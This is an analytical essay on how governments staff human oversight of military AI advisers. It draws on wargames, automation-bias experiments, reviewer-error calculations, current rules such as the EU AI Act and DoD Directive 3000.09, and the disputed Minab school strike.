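UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asked officials how they would buy an AI adviser, whereas the AI in the Arctic game was an opponent. It ran the exercise at regional meetings in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York in 2025. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that state delegations took part alongside people from industry, universities and civil society. They played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems, one of which would advise commanders on decisions that included the use of force.

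For each system, participants each voted for three of ten safeguards. In the votes on the AI adviser, consistently high shares went to regular legal reviews, a supplier's duty to keep the system reliable, and full access to information about its training and testing. Like the officials in RAND's exercises, the participants wanted information that only the developer had.

Many participants also wanted to take over a system's maintenance completely, although most of them said their governments lacked the staff or technical capacity to do so. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East strongly favored taking over maintenance and cast almost no votes for independent reviews. Those from Europe and North America were open to outside reviewers and seldom insisted on doing the maintenance themselves.

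Afina reports the votes by region, so readers can't tell how diplomats' votes differed from those of officers or company staff. Because the votes varied by region, anyone comparing European diplomats with Middle Eastern officers could easily mistake a regional difference for a professional one.

Participants then reviewed an incident involving AI, except in Geneva, where time ran out. They worried about automation bias, especially when people have to decide quickly, and recommended training users before deployment. But the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues suggest that being aware of this bias may not protect officials from it.

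A workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders, suggested that people trust AI more when its output matches what they already think. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how policy professionals, analysts, former military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis. When AI output matched their expectations, groups tended to treat it as confirmation. One participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." Groups also tended to set aside output that contradicted their expectations.

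That differs from the drone experiments, in which most people changed their answers when the robot disagreed. The difference is plausible, because someone trying to remember a symbol is less committed to an answer than a policy analyst with a theory about Russia. But much of the workshop's evidence is participants' reflections on how leaders might behave. It can also be reasonable to give more credit to advice that fits what you know. A better test would randomly vary whether the AI's advice is right and whether it agrees with each player's first judgment.

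The workshop's design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of technology. Every group went through the same crisis three times, first without disruptive technology, then with deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and finally with added warnings about bias. By the third round, the players knew the story, so any improvement in their decisions might have come from the warnings or from practice. Giving the groups the rounds in different orders would help separate these explanations.

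The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has also brought diplomats together with experts on nuclear weapons and AI, including participants from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. They spent two days on three scenarios about military AI and nuclear escalation. SIPRI said the discussions would inform a later publication, but its account of the workshop describes only the agenda, not the participants' conclusions.

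### Do diplomats hold back?

In the Norland exercise, the foreign minister wants to telephone Sudland while the defense minister wants to move the fleet. Their careers might explain the disagreement, since diplomats are commonly believed to prefer communication and delay, and soldiers to prefer action. It might also be explained by the roles the facilitator gave them, the options available or the crisis itself.

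Research on American officials contradicts the simple version of this belief. Using Cold War records, Casler (2021) argued that diplomats were more willing than military officers to use force to signal commitment in limited confrontations meant to deter an opponent. Officers advised only on what force could achieve with the capabilities available.

Casler later tested the idea in *Credibility, Organizational Politics, and Crisis Decision Making* (2024), which includes an experiment with more than 250 American national security officials. Diplomats tailored their advice to concerns about reputation, while military officials considered the forces available.

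Suppose Norland has promised to defend a small island, and Sudland's ships are approaching it. Norland's foreign minister might want to send a warship to show that the promise was serious. The defense minister, who knows that only one ship is fit to sail, might prefer to wait. If Norland had ten ships ready and had never made a promise, each minister might take the other's view.

An AI adviser could therefore influence the officer and the diplomat with different information. An estimate of Sudland's naval strength might persuade the officer, while a prediction that allies would see hesitation as weakness might persuade the diplomat. Nobody appears to have tested this. A study that gave both of them only the naval estimate could wrongly conclude that diplomats ignore AI.

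Officers' caution may also depend on the government they serve. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. Military regimes differ from civilian governments in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that officers become aggressive when they take power. But it is a reason to doubt that military training alone makes American officers cautious.

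The scenario can matter a great deal even when the players stay the same. In 2018, UNIDIR ran a one-day exercise on armed drones, not AI, for a small group of diplomats and military advisers who worked on arms control. Four teams, each playing one state, went through both a dispute over an island and a civil war in a neighboring country (Herby, 2018, *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs*).

Only one team deployed an armed drone in the island dispute, and none attacked with one. In the civil war, three of the four teams used armed drones. They valued them partly because losing a drone would create less pressure to escalate than losing a crewed aircraft, and partly because drones made it easier to fight through a proxy without being openly involved.

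The instructions and options probably explain some of this change. In the island dispute, the organizers told every team to avoid actions that would lead to direct armed conflict between states, so teams that showed restraint were partly following the rules. The teams could also use satellites, jamming or ordinary aircraft. Some rejected the drone because they thought it would be a weak signal of their claim to the island, which is a different motive from avoiding military action.

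The one team that didn't use drones in the civil war openly sent military advisers into the country, as a clearer sign that attacking them might bring its own state into the war. It also hoped that the UN Security Council would call for a ceasefire. Counting only drone use would make this team look like the most restrained of the four, although putting its own people in danger could have widened the war.

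Diplomats and the public may also differ over which countries they are prepared to attack. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (Scholten and Zhirkov, 2025) reports an experiment in which 147 US State Department employees and 985 members of the American public compared pairs of hypothetical countries and chose which one it would be more justified to strike. Both groups were less likely to choose democracies and American allies, but these preferences were considerably stronger among the employees.

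Part of the gap may come from education and social attitudes. Everyone in the State Department sample had been to college, compared with 46% of the public, and college-educated members of the public were also less willing to justify strikes on democracies. Inattention could contribute too. If some members of the public clicked at random, their answers would make every preference in that group look weaker.

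The forced choice made even respondents who opposed both strikes pick a target, so the results show which countries people would spare but not whether they would rather negotiate. The study included no military comparison group, and not everyone who works at the State Department is a diplomat.

None of this research separates the effect of a diplomat's training from the effect of the role the diplomat plays. An experiment could do so by giving Norland's crisis to diplomats and military officers from the same countries and randomly assigning them to play the foreign minister or the defense minister. Half of each profession would receive the 80% estimate from an AI and half from a human analyst. Every player would have the same options, including making a telephone call and asking for more time.

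*Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) called for governments and other funders to support experimental wargames on AI advice, because much of what we know about AI in nuclear crises rests on theory and historical analogy. Recruiting enough diplomats would be difficult. With 250 players making individual decisions, about the size of Casler's sample, the difference between diplomats and officers would be statistically significant only if AI advice changed diplomats' choices by roughly 25 percentage points more than officers'.

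Differences within each profession could also matter as much as the average difference between professions. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) studied 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, they argue that advisers' personal leanings on the use of force shape what states do. A team with a hawkish ambassador may therefore behave very differently from a team with a dovish one, even if both ambassadors have spent thirty years in the same foreign ministry.

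## What the findings imply for designing AI oversight roles

Every team playing Norland's cabinet needs someone to decide whether to believe the software's 80% estimate before the team acts on it. Giving a person that job doesn't guarantee a better decision. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The paper recommends measuring how often human reviewers succeed instead of assuming they do.

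In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace automation bias to three sources: the user, the system's design and the organization that deploys it. Their brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares two very similar American missile-defense systems. The Army preferred to run its Patriot system automatically, while the Navy left more decisions on its Aegis ships to sailors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries twice misidentified coalition aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's Patriot incidents, an operator had confirmed the wrong identification before the system fired. Critics blamed training that emphasized rote drills over high-level judgment.

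### Four oversight jobs

An air-defense operator may have to check a target, approve the shot and halt the system within seconds. A cabinet usually has more time and more people, so it can assign an operator to check the AI's output against other evidence, a challenger to look for errors and alternatives, an official to authorize action, and someone else to stop the system if necessary.

| Job | Knowledge | Information | Time | Authority | Support from exercises |
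|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The subject, and how the system tends to fail | Evidence that didn't come from the system | Enough to inspect that evidence | Mark an output as unverified | Direct |
| Challenger | How the AI works, and what else could explain the event | Test records, raw data and a separate source of advice | A start before the team agrees | Put an objection in front of the official | Indirect |
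| Authorizing official | Law, policy and the consequences of acting | The AI's estimate, the operator's own judgment and any objections | A right to ask for more, up to a deadline | Approve, refuse or wait | Indirect |
| Person who can stop the system | How to halt it, and how to manage without it | Monitoring that doesn't depend on the system | Minutes or seconds | Stop it without asking permission | Absent |

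"Direct" means people did the job in an experiment and researchers could score their performance. The aircraft and drone tasks meet that standard for operators, although neither was a full crisis exercise.

Medical research gives a better idea of how far expertise protects an operator. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, compared with a fall from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

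Operators also need an easy way to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra effort. If accepting the 80% estimate takes Norland's analyst one click and rejecting it takes a two-page memo, the analyst will probably accept too many estimates.

The case for a challenger, someone whose job is to object, comes from groups that didn't have one. Groups in the European Leadership Network's workshop readily accepted AI output that fit their views, and three of RAND's four groups overlooked the threat to their own communications. A challenger might have helped, but neither organizer compared groups with and without one.

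Asking the same AI for alternatives may not help a challenger catch its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people a model's two best answers to difficult questions. This raised people's accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly, but made no meaningful difference on those it had got wrong. If Norland's software has misread the blackout, its second explanation may be wrong too.

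The experiments by Horowitz, Lin-Greenberg and Whyte are relevant to authorizing officials because they show how professionals react to AI analysis or AI authority, but they don't show whether those professionals decided well. Erskine and Miller (2026) worry in *Computer says, “war”* that leaders who think of AI as humanlike will defer to it and shift the moral responsibility for going to war onto it. A government can reduce that temptation by naming the responsible official in advance.

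However, formal accountability may not change much by itself. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. But imposing accountability on pilots didn't significantly change their performance. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

The exercises don't measure how well people can stop an AI system. The Stanford game didn't test whether anyone could shut the AI weapon down in time, and RAND's players weren't sure the government could disable the dangerous machines. The players' doubt is a useful hint about what an oversight role requires.

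Switching off an AI is safe only if people can do its work. On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot shut itself off after ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the crew then stalled the plane. Pilots could override the MCAS software on Boeing's 737 Max, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that Boeing hadn't communicated the change to them well, and they didn't react as the company had assumed. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Whoever can stop Norland's grid software therefore needs a rehearsed plan for running the grid by hand.

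### Remedies for automation bias

One remedy is to record a person's judgment before showing them the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 adults from Spain. Participants read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in two cases and the wrong one in the third. In that third case, 66.2% of the people who gave their judgment before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who gave it afterward.

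Much of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment. When asked to confirm or change their answer, 43.2% of them gave the right one, compared with 34.2% of the people who had started with the AI, a difference that could be chance. Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's answer, while another 67 gave the noncommittal answer, "medium." In a crisis, such doubt might make a cabinet wait, which would help if the AI had recommended an attack but do harm if it had correctly warned of one.

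The first judgment is therefore worth keeping even if the person later changes their mind. If the head of Norland's grid writes down "equipment failure" and switches to "sabotage" after reading the software's report, the prime minister should see both answers and ask what changed. This record should supplement the AI's advice, because in the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of people who had already seen its assessments judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of people who hadn't.

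Making people think first doesn't always reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three measures of this kind failed to do so.

Designers can also show overseers the system's test results. West Point cadets took an adviser's testing into account, though young civilians barely did. Officials often don't see such evidence. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet fewer than one in five of the people it rates as high risk reoffend, a figure the software doesn't show officials.

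Norland's cabinet would need test results for the particular question it was asking. A record of correctly diagnosing grid faults is weak evidence that the software can attribute an attack to Sudland. Someone other than the developer should also produce the results, since the officials in RAND's European exercises depended on what the developer told them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American campaign group ARI, argues for certifying AI weapons before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know when a system is most likely to fail.

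More information on the screen can raise confidence without improving judgment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that listed an AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared predicted probabilities, like Norland's 80%, with written explanations. Explanations were best at helping people recover from the AI's errors on law-school admission questions but did worst on another reasoning task, although the differences on that task weren't significant. A government can't assume that a display that worked in one setting will work in its crisis room.

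How the system phrases its advice may matter more. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical or police help to people in mental health crises. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the biased AI flagged information without recommending an action, both groups kept to the unbiased decisions they had made without AI. Norland's software could likewise report unusual naval communications without recommending a cyberattack. The cabinet would lose some speed, but this is one of the few measures that researchers have tested on both experts and non-experts.

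Independent verification goes further by requiring someone to consult evidence that didn't come from the AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that ranks it among the most effective remedies. But the check has to be practical. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. An engineer can quickly photograph a transformer, but confirming that a foreign navy was responsible could take weeks. In that case, the cabinet should see the estimate labeled as unverified.

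A person can sign off on an AI's decision without checking it. *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, argues that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions stop paying attention and gradually lose the skill to supervise it.

### Training people to accept and refuse advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A trained operator in Norland might therefore reject a false accusation against Sudland but still fail to inspect a transformer that the software hadn't flagged.

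People who have taken a course on AI can also be misled by its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

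The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training might have prevented a larger loss.

These results favor drills that mix right and wrong advice over lectures about bias. If every recommendation in a drill is wrong, people can succeed by rejecting everything, and if every one is right, they learn to approve everything. Trainers should score responses to right and wrong advice separately. Afterward, they should tell people how often the real system makes mistakes, since a drill needs far more errors than a good system would produce.

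An organization can't certify an individual operator from one drill. Someone who catches all the errors in 20 cases of wrong advice could still have a true miss rate of up to 14% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). The organization could get a more useful estimate by pooling the results of all its operators over several drills.

People also need to rehearse refusing, because refusal is partly a social act. In one drill, Norland's software might recommend a cyberattack based on a planted error, and a junior analyst would have to tell the prime minister that the evidence was inadequate. In another, the recommendation would be sound, and refusing it would leave the port undefended. The evidence for such drills is indirect. The Patriot incidents suggest that rote practice encourages approval. But the Navy trained its crews to be skeptical of Aegis, and the crew of the *Vincennes* still made a fatal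 mistake by disregarding correct information. Drills that reward only refusal could make that mistake more likely.

### When either of two reviewers can block the advice

How much a second reviewer reduces errors depends on how often both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer follows wrong advice 18.2% of the time, the estimated rate for young members of the public in the aircraft task, and either can block the action. If their errors are independent, both will follow the wrong advice 3.3% of the time (0.182 × 0.182). If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 18.2%.

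Real pairs probably fall somewhere between. If *p* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the chance that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two civilian reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, 10.8% of wrong advice would get past both of them. A single West Point cadet followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time. Two civilians would do better than one cadet only if the correlation between their errors was below about a third.

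Reviewers also sometimes block correct advice. The published figures don't show how often this happens, because they count people who already agreed with the AI as rejecting its advice. For the table below, we assume that each reviewer blocks 10% of correct recommendations and that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations followed (of 100) | Correct recommendations blocked (of 900) |
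|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 90 |
| Two, independent errors | 3 | 171 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of error | 11 | 131 |
| Two, identical errors | 18 | 90 |

An independent second reviewer prevents about 15 wrong actions but blocks an additional 81 correct ones. On these assumptions, the reviewer is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation is at least 5.4 times as harmful as blocking a correct one. That seems likely for a missile strike, which can start a war, but less so for moving ships out of a threatened port.

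A government could therefore let either reviewer block an attack but require both to block a precaution. If the reviewers' errors were independent, the cabinet would act on 33% of wrong recommendations under the rule for precautions but reject only 1% of correct ones. Moving the fleet unnecessarily may be acceptable in exchange for almost never leaving it exposed, provided that Sudland doesn't mistake the movement for preparation to attack.

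The worst arrangement is to have reviewers who accept the same wrong advice but reject different pieces of correct advice. For example, two analysts might both believe the same misleading report but reject different sound reports for personal reasons. The pair would then follow 18 of the 100 wrong recommendations, the same number as a single reviewer, but block 171 correct ones instead of 90.

The available evidence gives little reason to expect two reviewers to make errors independently. In the study by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow incorrect automated directions and to miss problems the automation hadn't reported. Those crews worked together, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from reviewers who work separately.

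Using a second AI as a reviewer creates a similar risk. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI advisers. When teams started with the right answer, wrong AI advice misled them only 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

Reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes if they start with different evidence and record their judgments before discussing them. In Norland, the head of the grid could inspect the port while an intelligence analyst examined Sudland's naval communications. Asking two analysts to read the same summary would take nearly as much work and probably catch fewer mistakes.

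### Diplomats and members of the public on crisis teams

A diplomat might supply some of that difference. Carnegie's 2024 exercise on an AI adviser in the National Security Council suggests why the difference could be valuable. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes how a group of technology and regional experts responded to a simulated Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organizers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences.

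The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts at the table. A good challenger would do the same, but it would take time in a crisis, especially if nobody had answered those questions beforehand.

The exercise also raised the possibility that advisers would be too intimidated to disagree with an AI. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought AI was most likely to worsen groupthink when the group trusted it too much.

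Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn that the agency that builds the adviser could gain influence over the others. The Defense Department has more money than the State Department, so it might build the most capable system, which might reflect the department's assumptions. They report no comparison group and don't say how many experts took part, so these are possibilities to test, not measured effects.

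If a defense ministry builds the adviser, the case for including diplomats becomes stronger. Casler's experiment suggests they would pay more attention to reputation than officers would. A diplomat might notice that the software's options didn't include a telephone call, or that its assessment of Sudland's threat left out a promise made to an ally. The experts in Carnegie's exercise found it hard to tell whether China's moves came from a person or an AI, and a diplomat might be able to ask a contact in Beijing.

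Members of the public could also suggest options that officials overlook, and their presence could make a decision more legitimate. When RAND's players disagreed about what civilians should do, for example, someone from outside government might have known better which requests people would follow. But one or two citizens can't represent a country, and a government can't work out which humans should control lethal decisions just from the public's wish for human control.

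Adding people to an oversight group has serious drawbacks, because each one needs a briefing and may make it harder to agree in time. Diversity didn't noticeably reduce bias in the group experiments on hawkishness, so it can't replace a challenger who has a clear task and their own evidence.

Weak technical knowledge matters more in some roles than in others. A diplomat who can't judge sensor data shouldn't be the operator who checks it, but may be very good at explaining what a foreign government's statement means. People outside defense can have technical knowledge too, and an AI engineer with no military background might make the best challenger.

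Accountability is the strongest reason to treat diplomats and lay members differently. A foreign minister holds an office and can answer to parliament for advice that proves disastrous, while a citizen whom the government invited that morning has no such position. If that citizen blocked a correct warning and people died, it would be unclear who was accountable.

A sensible compromise would give diplomats a defined role during the crisis, as challengers or authorizing officials, and consult members of the public beforehand. Citizens could take weeks, instead of ten minutes, to help decide which actions should never rest on an AI's recommendation alone, or how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Elected officials would remain responsible for applying the rules. The exercises don't show that this would produce better decisions, but it would avoid the delay and confusion of adding untrained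 people to an emergency meeting.

### What current rules require

Three sets of rules cover parts of this problem, but none would fully govern the software in Norland's cabinet room.

| Rule | Applies to | What it asks for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Military AI, including decision support | Training, testing and the ability to deactivate a malfunctioning system | Not legally binding |
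| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force, realistic testing and trained operators | Doesn't cover cyber capabilities or general advice to leaders |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes |

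The Political Declaration comes closest to covering a crisis adviser. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It says that personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Including the people who approve its use is important because a government might otherwise train its analysts but not its ministers. Under the declaration, each country decides what training is sufficient.

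Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so it has more force within the US military. It requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions. It would apply to the AI weapon in the Stanford game, but not to an American equivalent of Norland's software, which recommends a cyberattack to a cabinet.

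Article 14 describes the oversight jobs in the most detail. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse what it recommends, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification is valuable because two people who discuss a match before judging it are more likely to share an error.

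Because of the military exclusion, these safeguards wouldn't protect Norland's cabinet from bad advice about Sudland's navy, even if Norland belonged to the EU. They might still apply to software that controlled the civilian electricity supply. During a single blackout, the law could therefore require a stop procedure for the AI system controlling the electricity supply but not for the one advising on war.

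None of the three rules limits how many errors a human overseer may miss. A ministry could provide a trained operator and a stop button without ever finding out whether the operator notices wrong advice. Regular drills with planted errors would test this, and an independent auditor could report the results to parliament without revealing how the system works.

### The Minab school strike

A strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. It killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Kahn and colleagues note that the US military reportedly used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, extensively to speed up its operations in the war. Whether AI contributed to this strike is disputed.

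*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article relaying a CNN report, says that an investigation began in March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the results. The Pentagon still hadn't released them by November 26, according to Newsweek.

Newsweek describes unofficial accounts in the press that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) also attributes its account to officials involved in the investigation, but Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and Iran is a party to the war. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook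 India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

These explanations would call for different remedies. If an old database listed the school as a military site, two reviewers using that database would probably both have approved the strike, while a recent satellite image might have prevented it. If commanders ignored a warning, the person who gave it needed more authority. To establish that automation bias was the cause, investigators would have to know what the software displayed, what other evidence the reviewers had and how long they had to check it.
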